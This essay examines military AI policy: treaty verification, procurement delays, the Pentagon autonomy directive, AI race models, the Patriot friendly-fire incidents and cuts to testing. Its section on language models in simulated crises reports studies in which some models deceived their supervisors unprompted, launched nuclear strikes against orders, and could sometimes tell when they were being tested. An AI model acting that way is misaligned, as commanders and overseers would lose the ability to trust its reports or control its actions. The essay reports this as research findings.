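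It also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state. If they wrongly accuse a compliant state 10 percent of the time, and it suffers the same penalty as a cheat, restraint is worth only 2.8 and the chance of catching a real cheat has to reach 60 percent to deter cheating. Accusations would be hard to trust. If one member in five cheats and inspectors catch half of the cheats, then out of 100 members they will accuse 10 guilty ones and 8 innocent ones. Errors of this size are plausible when inspectors have to judge software that can recognise people for both legal and illegal purposes.

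A single figure for *q* doesn't show how soon cheating would be detected. If a government that cheats has an independent 10 percent chance of exposure each year, it has about a 52 percent chance of being found out within seven years (1 − 0.9^7). That might deter a government planning for a long peace, but not one planning to attack within months. The Soviet biological programme lasted about fifteen years before Pasechnik's defection revealed its size.

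The calculation also covers only the cheating state's incentives. The state that kept its word gets 1 point while the other cheats, and a later penalty may not make up for a lost battle. A treaty could reduce this danger by allowing members to prepare defences, as the chemical and biological treaties do. Britain could then study captured autonomous drones, train its soldiers to hide from them and build weapons to shoot them down without fielding such drones itself. The better those defences worked, the less a rival would gain by cheating, so a treaty could deter it with a lower chance of detection.

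## Whether rules slow armed forces and defence firms

A treaty that every rival obeyed could still harm Britain if it made the armed forces slower to adopt AI or drove defence firms abroad. Ministers have warned that a treaty would hold back research, while Lord Browne expected clear rules to help industry. Nobody can measure the effects of a treaty that doesn't exist, but there is evidence on what delays military AI today and how existing rules have affected armies and companies.

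### What delays military AI in Britain

The House of Commons Defence Committee collected 22 written submissions and questioned researchers, companies and ministers for *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). It concluded that the Ministry of Defence described AI as a technology that would transform war but in practice treated it as a novelty. Witnesses knew of few projects that had got beyond small trials.

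In CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), Di Cooke looked at how the ministry buys AI after a round of reforms and found many of the same obstacles.

| Obstacle | House of Commons Defence Committee | CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | The ministry has masses of it, but much is unlabelled or closed to developers | Standard contracts do not settle rights to training data and model weights |
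| **Skills** | Pay is below the market rate, and experts work apart from the people who buy equipment | Buyers need training to judge whether an AI system works |
| **Contracting** | Procedures suit ships and aircraft, and are too slow for start-ups | Before the reforms, contracts above £20 million took 6.5 years on average to award |
| **Computing and testing** | A cloud service for secret data missed its 2022 deadline | The ministry's trial facility for testing models needs permanent funding |

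Neither study ranks the obstacles or lists the law on autonomous weapons among them. This omission may suggest that the law does not slow armed forces or defence firms, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The Commons committee chose not to take evidence on lethal force because the Lords had just covered it, and Cooke studied procurement. Witnesses also could not have reported the burden of a treaty on autonomous weapons, because no government had signed one.

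They did complain about other rules. A small company cannot work on sensitive data until its staff have security clearance, and some had waited a long time for it. American export controls hindered joint projects with the United States and Australia, although the three governments loosened them in August 2024. But RAND Europe, a research institute, told the committee that Britain's strong regulatory regime and rule of law helped to attract AI investors.

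Safety testing can also cause delay. Cooke cites a 2025 finding by the European Defence Agency that armed forces need to update AI models too often to repeat the full approval process each time. Such delays could matter a great deal in a war like Ukraine's, where Russian jamming ruined the accuracy of an American shell within six weeks. Drone software that waited six months for approval would be out of date before it was used. Cooke would keep the tests but give quick approval to models that engineers have retrained on fresh data for the same task. A new design or a new task would still require the full process.

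The head of the armed forces, Sir Richard Knighton, also seems to blame procedure more than law. In June 2026 he announced a task force that can bypass the usual procurement and recruitment processes, as Koopman reported. Knighton complained that Britain's adversaries are not "constrained by the same ethical and moral boundaries", but he did not ask to loosen Britain's own. He said humans would remain accountable for lethal force.

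Companies mostly complain about money. In May, the trade association techUK questioned 45 current or recent suppliers to the Ministry of Defence (18 small, 12 medium-sized and 15 large) for its *Survey of defence tech suppliers reveals deepening harm from investment uncertainty* (2026). In the previous six months, 73 percent had had a contract suspended or cancelled and 87 percent had faced funding delays or cuts. Asked for the causes, 28 companies named the government's still unpublished Defence Investment Plan, 19 named the ministry's general shortage of money, 10 named delays to reform and senior appointments, and 10 named a lack of officials to write contracts. Regulation is not among the causes techUK lists.

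Of the 45, 42 were reconsidering their investment or hiring. In March, industry representatives had told members of Parliament that manufacturers could go to Germany, Poland or the United States instead (Breaking Defense, 2026). They named Germany even though it has at times backed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

The survey is a limited test of regulation because its questions were about contracts and funding, and members of a trade association have an interest in pressing for orders. The answers would not have revealed whether a company had abandoned a product because it feared a future ban. Still, the firms had every reason to mention whatever was hurting them most, and for the majority that was the government's delay in deciding what to buy. The government has since published the plan.

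### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon rule on autonomous weapons dating from 2012, is the closest thing to a natural test of whether rules slow armed forces. It binds only American forces, so it is the kind of one-sided restraint that British ministers fear.

The directive requires a review by senior officials in addition to the review that every American weapon must pass. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a covered weapon needs approval before formal development begins from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent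 military need.

The officials must check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or request instructions. These conditions resemble the restrictions in the two-tier treaty that the ICRC and others propose. The directive contains nothing like the treaty's outright bans, so it is evidence only of the drawbacks the restrictions might have.

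Many weapons do not have to go through the review. The directive exempts guns like the Phalanx that defend a crewed ship under human supervision, as well as weapons that only pursue targets an operator has selected. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, creates a working group to advise the reviewers, and requires users to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. It left the basic procedure much the same. In January 2023, DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, described the directive as a sign of the department's commitment to responsible development.

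In 2019, seven years after the rule took effect, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense noted that either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or officials had waived the review for every one that did. Engineers may also have avoided designs that would have needed signatures from three senior officials. That would be a real loss of capability, but it would not show up in a list of refusals.

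Officials later became less forthcoming. DefenseScoop (2023) asked over several months whether any weapon had gone through the revised process, and in June 2026 DefenseScoop (2026) found the Pentagon still largely unwilling to discuss how it applied the directive. Reviewers are not publicly known to have refused or delayed any weapon. Such cases may exist, but officials who wanted to blame the directive for a lost capability would have had good reason to name one.

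Replicator, a Pentagon programme announced in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines by August 2025, looked likely to put more pressure on the directive. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described technological and personnel problems as well as the legal and ethical choices ahead. The programme delivered hundreds of machines instead of thousands, but the problems that the Wall Street Journal reported did not come from the directive. Some machines were unreliable, others were too expensive or too slow to build, and officials had trouble finding software to control drones from different makers.

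Other Pentagon procedures seem to have slowed useful weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Pete Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the historically long approvals for buying and fielding equipment that shoots down drones. But a government can simplify its own procedures without taking a position on a treaty, and most supporters of a treaty don't object to weapons that destroy drones.

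The directive's future is uncertain. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*), and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. A week after the memorandum, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger American troops and allies if it sped up fielding or weakened commanders' control. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose planners had a timetable by 2 December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

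Congress may soon have better evidence. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of waiving the review. Each notice must describe the weapon and explain the waiver. Frequent waivers would suggest that the normal process is too slow for urgent needs, while an absence of waivers as new autonomous weapons kept entering service would make the process look much less burdensome.

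### What companies ask for

Some companies have asked for more laws. The German engineering leaders cited by Lord Browne wanted laws on dual-use weapons as well as autonomous ones. A manufacturer of motors, cameras or navigation software may sell the same part to a farm-machinery company and a drone company. If the law is vague, the manufacturer cannot be sure which customers will get it into legal trouble.

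Asking for clear law does not necessarily mean asking for strict law, however. Most engineering firms would lose little if governments banned drones that hunt people, because they do not make them. A specialist such as Helsing, a German company that builds AI-guided attack drones, could lose far more. UNA-UK's claim that the technology industry widely supports new law has the same problem. The charity cites a Future of Life Institute pledge whose signatories promised not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons, but people who have already made that promise are not the best guide to how much the makers of such weapons would lose from a ban.

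British ministers did want new law for uncrewed ships, a product that unclear law can hold up. International collision rules require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing", and a company that wants to run a ship from shore needs to know whether cameras and microphones count. Until someone settles the question, it may struggle to find an insurer or a customer. The restrictions in a two-tier treaty could similarly help a weapons maker by making clear what limits on time, area and targets its drone had to observe. The treaty's bans would not help, because they would take a product off the market. The government's position on bans is therefore reasonable, but its position on restrictions is hard to reconcile with its maritime policy.

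### Evidence from environmental rules

Economists have studied the effect of regulation on competitiveness most thoroughly in environmental policy. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed standards can lead companies to innovations that partly or even fully offset the cost of compliance. They reasoned that pollution is often a sign of waste, and that managers who have never had to look for this waste may not know about it.

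One of their examples is Raytheon, the American missile maker, which cleaned its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. American law and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, forced it to stop. Its scientists at first thought this would be impossible, but they found a reusable cleaning agent that lowered costs and improved the average quality of the boards.

A few successes do not show how regulation usually affects companies. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a review of later research by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that countries that were first to adopt strict rules could lose trade, jobs and productivity, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses were small compared with the effects of factors such as transport costs and distance to customers. The rules did encourage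 innovation in clean technology, but the gains did not seem large enough to cover what the regulated companies had spent.

This evidence counts against the stronger claims on both sides, because regulation seldom ruins an industry and seldom earns companies back what it costs them. The average result fits fairly well with Abiri's argument that good rules need not slow developers much, but not with the hope that such rules will make companies more profitable.

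The findings may not carry over to weapons, because a defence company often has one main buyer. A factory that finds a cheaper, cleaner process can win customers from its competitors, but a drone maker that finds a cheap way to meet a new rule gains nothing unless the Ministry of Defence decides to buy drones. The ministry pays many compliance costs through higher prices, so a rule may leave a contractor's profits intact but reduce the number of drones the army can afford. The ministry can also write safety requirements into its contracts without waiting for a law.

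These differences are smaller for companies that also have civilian customers. James Black of RAND Europe told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the ministry has much less influence over such suppliers than over traditional defence contractors. A company that develops a reliable way to test image-recognition software for drones might also sell that method to carmakers, and could profit from a strict standard in the way Porter and van der Linde described.

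Studies of competitiveness are also limited in what they can show about war. An economist may fairly call a rule's effect small if it adds 2 percent to an industry's costs, but the same rule could be disastrous for an army if it removed the one function that lets a drone work under jamming.

### Small firms and lost exports

Compliance is hardest on small companies because much of the cost is fixed. If testing and documenting a product costs £200,000, that is 0.2 percent of a £100 million contract but 5 percent of a £4 million one. In May 2026 the Ministry of Defence awarded contracts to 13 start-ups, each of which could receive up to £4 million. Start-ups must also pay for compliance before they know whether they will win any work. Dr Simona Soare of Lancaster University told the Commons committee that fewer than one in five British AI start-ups lasts four years, so many could not survive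 a long approval process.

This could hurt the armed forces as well as the firms, because much of Britain's AI talent works in small companies. Governments can reduce the problem by testing products at public expense or accepting one certificate for several contracts. Cooke proposes that companies with a civilian AI certificate should need only an additional check for defence work. She also wants the ministry to publish how much evidence it requires at each level of risk, so that small firms don't have to spend money guessing.

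Exports are a harder problem, and their history gives some support to the advantage argument. Since 1987 the United States and its partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement, have restricted sales of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. For years American governments were reluctant to sell large armed drones to several Arab countries. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Jordan also turned to China after the United States refused its request, although by 2019 Jordan was trying to sell the drones. American companies lost business, and the buyers got armed drones anyway. Trump loosened the American policy in 2020.

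A treaty on autonomous weapons could bind buyers as well as sellers. If a country promised not to use drones that hunt people, neither Chinese nor British companies could sell them to it. But if Britain joined, its firms would lose any sales of banned weapons to countries outside the treaty, and competitors based outside it could make those sales instead. The cost to British firms would depend on which countries joined and how broadly the treaty defined the banned weapons. A ban on everything that uses machine learning would shut them out of a large and growing market, whereas a ban using China's narrow definition would cost them almost nothing.

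### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also restrict weapons by barring customers from using their products for certain purposes. In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept any lawful use, in line with his January order on AI contracts.

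Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, refused. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence but said current models were not reliable enough to control them. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

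The quarrel was partly about words. In their October article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn explained that Amodei's "fully autonomous weapons" meant something different from the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems", which include the Phalanx. They also doubted that large language models, such as Anthropic's, would add much to autonomous weapons yet, because these weapons need narrow software that can run on a small computer.

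Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while the case continued, though other agencies could use its models. In June Trump's memorandum went further by barring suppliers from disabling models that the armed forces had already deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). In October Horowitz and Kahn still described the affair as a "public rupture".

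The Pentagon reasonably worried that if an army built its planning around one company's model, the company could object in the middle of a war to what the army was doing. However, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. The armed forces faced losing a tool they were already using because the government chose to stop buying it, not because the exceptions had hindered them.

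Limits set by Congress or a treaty would apply to every supplier, so no company could win a contract by dropping them and no commander would have to study one company's terms of use. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the Senate's draft defence bill contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, and they think confusion about the technology has already affected policy. Cooke recommends that British contracts require minimum notice before a supplier can withdraw a service, and that a neutral third party keep copies of the model and its training data. These measures would protect the Ministry of Defence if a supplier went bankrupt or cut off access, but the ministry would still have to negotiate over what it could use the model for.

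## Whether racing makes the racers less safe

A testing rule that delays a weapon by six months weakens an army only if the untested weapon would have made the army safer. Supporters of racing usually assume it would. Vice President JD Vance, whom Abiri quotes, presented American leadership in AI as the protection against "weaponized AI". Theorists have tried to work out when a race harms even the winner.

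### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

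A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, where *e* is enmity, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, *s* is 1 and nobody takes a risk. If *µ* is only 1, skill matters less relative to cutting corners, so *s* falls to one half and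 the winner has an even chance of causing a disaster.

Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose *µ* is still 2, enmity is still 1, and the two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both take every precaution and the stronger team wins safely. If each knows only its own, its best choice of safety is half its capability. The stronger team then chooses 0.75, wins, and has a 25 percent chance of disaster.

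If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one will give up all its precautions, raising its score to 1.2, because a disaster would be no worse for it than its rival's success. The stronger team can then stay ahead only if it cuts its safety level to 0.3, so it wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability had been 0.4, the stronger one could have taken every precaution and still won. Full knowledge therefore makes a race safer when one team is far ahead, but much more dangerous when the teams are close.

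The table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities, with the same *µ* and enmity.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% |

Adding a third team raises the danger in every row of the table, but more rivals do not always make a race more dangerous. When skill matters far more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, only the weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

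In the example with full knowledge, the race harms its leader. The stronger team would also have won if both had taken every precaution, so racing doesn't change who wins but cuts the leader's expected payoff from 1 to 0.3. The weaker team gets 0 either way, so it has no reason to agree to a limit. At an enmity of 0.5, a limit that kept both teams fully safe would raise the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the other team's from 0.3 to 0.5. Even in this simple model, a treaty appeals to both sides only if each would rather see the other succeed than have everyone suffer.

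### Luck, hostility and hidden progress

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck, and used a number called decisiveness to describe how much a small lead matters. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 95 percent of the time when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up the same amount of safety increases a state's chance of winning by more.

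Luck also changes the result about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is less risky when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when decisiveness is high. This is because some states discover that they are far apart and compete less hard. During the Manhattan Project, the American government did not know how far Germany had got. This was partly why it pressed on even though American physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

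For military AI, this suggests that openness would usually help, since new weapons in Ukraine have often lost their edge within weeks or months. But a ministry that believes AI decides battles will act as if the race were highly decisive, and news that its rival is close behind could then persuade it to skip tests. That is one more reason for treaty inspectors not to reveal how good a rival's software is.

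In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model states that choose between deploying a technology now and waiting until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state waits unless it catches up. If it is capable and very hostile, it may take the risk of deploying while still behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes the model as combining the security dilemma with a patent race, and notes the perverse result that safety research can increase the danger. For example, a government might judge a weapon with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster too dangerous to use. If engineers reduce the chance to 10 percent and the government then deploys the weapon, the actual risk rises from zero to 10 percent.

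A newer paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models two firms choosing how fast to advance when either could cause a disaster for both. In their model, the firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The last result fits better with the work of Emery-Xu and his colleagues than with the original warning about too much information. Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for any real pair of states, so the models can illustrate how a race might hurt its winner but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

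People also respond to a race in ways one might not expect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a "safe" choice moved a player forward one step, while an "unsafe" choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

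The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the players did not. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices either. The opponent's behavior mattered most, since an unsafe move by one player raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 percent. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned that analysis in advance, and the effect was statistically significant in one version (*p* = 0.048) and not in another (*p* = 0.113).

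Many players in this game took the risk even though they would bear the harm themselves. This gives some reason to doubt that a government would slow down just because its untested weapons mainly endangered its own troops, although the players were not generals and the sums they risked were small.

### Superintelligence and nuclear weapons

A country racing to build AI far beyond human ability may be overtaken, may set off a war, or may lose control of the AI it builds, as Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Two of them had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people who favour racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma and overlook how much racing encourages the other side to race.

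An AI arms race could lead to war in several ways. Automated forces leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which might tempt some of them to let software decide on a nuclear launch. The temptation would be strongest for a weaker state that was losing ground. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if the leadership had been killed, is a precedent. Two countries might also disagree about how much their AI was worth militarily, so that each expected to win a war. Or one country might attack to stop the other from getting too far ahead.

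*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that last step. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to bomb a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. The worry about decision time doesn't depend on superintelligence, because it applies to software that armies already have. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons addresses part of this worry, but only for their two countries.

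A 1983 incident shows what a human can add to an automated warning system. On 26 September, sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to signal that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A program might have applied the same reasoning if its designers had thought of it, but Petrov did not need anyone to have thought of it beforehand. This is only one case, though, and people remember it because he was right.

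Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the danger of losing control is a reason to race. If the United States is comfortably ahead, he wrote in 2024, it can "cash in" part of its lead and spend the time on safety. This is correct in Armstrong's model, where a leader with a big enough lead takes every precaution. But the American lead in 2026 was somewhere between two and eight months, which may not be enough. The leader also has to want to use its lead for safety, and Pete Hegseth's orders to the Pentagon, which put speed first, suggest that the United States might not.

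### The Patriot shootings

The best-documented accidents with a highly automated weapon happened in the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to FlightGlobal, American Patriot missiles deployed to intercept Iraqi missiles shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of what went wrong. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had taken the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit.

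The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had failed. The Patriot's software misidentified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in what American investigators called "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the programmed criteria for identifying such missiles were too wide and the rules for opening fire were not robust enough. The RAF inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary*, also listed the crew's training and the battery's operating on its own as factors.

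After that, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters, wanting only to prepare, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. At the end of the interceptor's flight, its seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a missile. An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

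Defense Science Board (2005), a report by the Pentagon's outside advisers, found that Patriot operators had learned to trust the system's software and that the operating protocol was "largely automatic". That might have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units faced nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights. With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier could produce a large share of false alarms. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

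The same advisers judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles, and none did any damage. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the friendly fire rate of 18 percent, or two of eleven engagements, unacceptable.

The shootings also harmed the American war effort by leaving the United States, in effect, without missile defence. It could no longer trust the Patriots, so the Air Force withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and permission from above would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. By luck, Iraq fired nothing more that the Patriots would have needed to stop.

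The Patriot case supports the claim that an unsafe weapon can weaken its owner, but it provides little evidence about racing. The system had been in service since 1984, and Hawley warned about its automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, which left the Army eleven years to fix the problem. Operational tests also produced some of the same mistakes. But the Army was pleased with the Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War and cut the crews' training instead.

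### Testing in a hurry

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. Congress had created the office in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth called parts of it redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. That September, the office's last two directors wrote in War on the Rocks (2025) that they had seen the risks of fielding software-based systems "without rigorous testing and evaluation".

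Both men had run the office, so they know its work well but also have a stake in it. The armed services do most of the testing themselves, and a smaller office might still catch the worst faults. But it loses the capacity to look closely at many programmes at once, just as Hegseth wants AI to arrive faster.

Tests do find faults in this kind of equipment. In July 2025, during a Navy trial off California, one uncrewed boat stalled and another ran into it. Nobody was hurt, and the engineers learned of the problem before it could do more harm in a war. But there is no well-documented public case of an army that shortened the tests of an AI weapon and then had an accident that fuller tests would have prevented. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because armies keep their failure reports secret and a drone that misses because of jamming looks much like one that misses because nobody tested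 its software over snow. Scharre's warning about haste therefore rests mainly on a plausible mechanism and on evidence from older machines such as the Osprey.

### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of eight invented nations over 14 turns. Each model played each of three scenarios ten times. The models could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that all five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly. Most actions were peaceful, but most of the models had a few runs that turned very violent or nuclear.

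In 2025, Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with twelve newer models. Some models deceived their supervisors without being told to, and some launched a nuclear strike against orders. Fujimoto and Benz note that models with better reasoning were not safer.

In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of them, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly, and the models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. That matters if an arms race leaves leaders less time to decide.

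These rates do not carry over to real command. The researcher wrote the scenario and the list of possible actions, and including many levels of nuclear force may have made the models more likely to use them. The models' choices also had no real consequences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that current systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt, so a model might behave better or worse in a real crisis. Above all, no nuclear state is known to have given a language model authority to launch anything. A model is more likely to summarise intelligence or draft options for officers, who may ignore its work.

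Simulations are more useful for comparing models and finding the conditions in which one becomes erratic. They need many runs, because a model that uses no nuclear weapons in ten games could still use them in as many as 26 percent of games, at the usual 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). After 1,200 games without nuclear use, that upper limit would be about 0.25 percent. Human players provide a useful baseline. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found broad agreement, although the models could be more aggressive. A better experiment for learning about real command would give a model's advice to some teams of officers but not others, and compare which teams escalated.

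### The dangers of falling behind

A government could accept all this and still think weakness more dangerous. An army that fields its systems too late because it tests everything may invite the attack it was preparing for. The evidence on arms races and war, which Emery-Xu and colleagues describe as mixed, gives this view some support. Michael Wallace, whose spending test Scharre borrowed, found that rapid arming often preceded war. Later studies found that brief bursts of arming did not raise the risk, and that most arms races were associated with more conflict, but those involving nuclear weapons or bitter rivals were not.

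Deterrence may explain the nuclear exception. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for forty years without fighting directly. But a long peace is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 46 percent (0.99^77). Deterrence is also a poor argument for skipping tests, because it depends on weapons that an enemy believes will work and that will not go off by mistake.

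Automation can also prevent mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, so a more automated decision might have saved the passengers. Ding (2024), however, argues that the accident happened partly because officials and contractors had developed the software without enough contact with the sailors who would use it. He says the same about the Patriot shootings, a 2017 collision involving the USS *John S. McCain*, and software problems during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, none of which involved systems produced by an AI race.

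### What slowing down would change

Some of these dangers come from haste, and others would remain if every government took its time.

| Danger | What haste adds | What rules could do |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon fails in unfamiliar conditions | Fewer tests in fewer places | Require realistic tests before use |
| Crews trust software too much | Shorter training | Set standards for training and supervision |
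| Automated forces escalate faster than leaders can react | Little, since well-tested systems are fast too | Limit what both sides automate |
| Enemies or criminals copy the software | Weaker security | Require better security, though enemies will still capture drones |

A country can deal with the first two dangers alone, since an army benefits from testing its drones whatever its rival does. But in a war like Ukraine's, waiting six months for tests might lead to more deaths than using faulty drones would, so a sensible rule would let commanders shorten the tests.

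Fast escalation is different, because a country that slows down its own systems may only give its rival more time to strike first. Neither side can remove that danger by testing more carefully, and it would exist even if both had developed their software without rushing. A government needs its rival's agreement most on this part of the problem.
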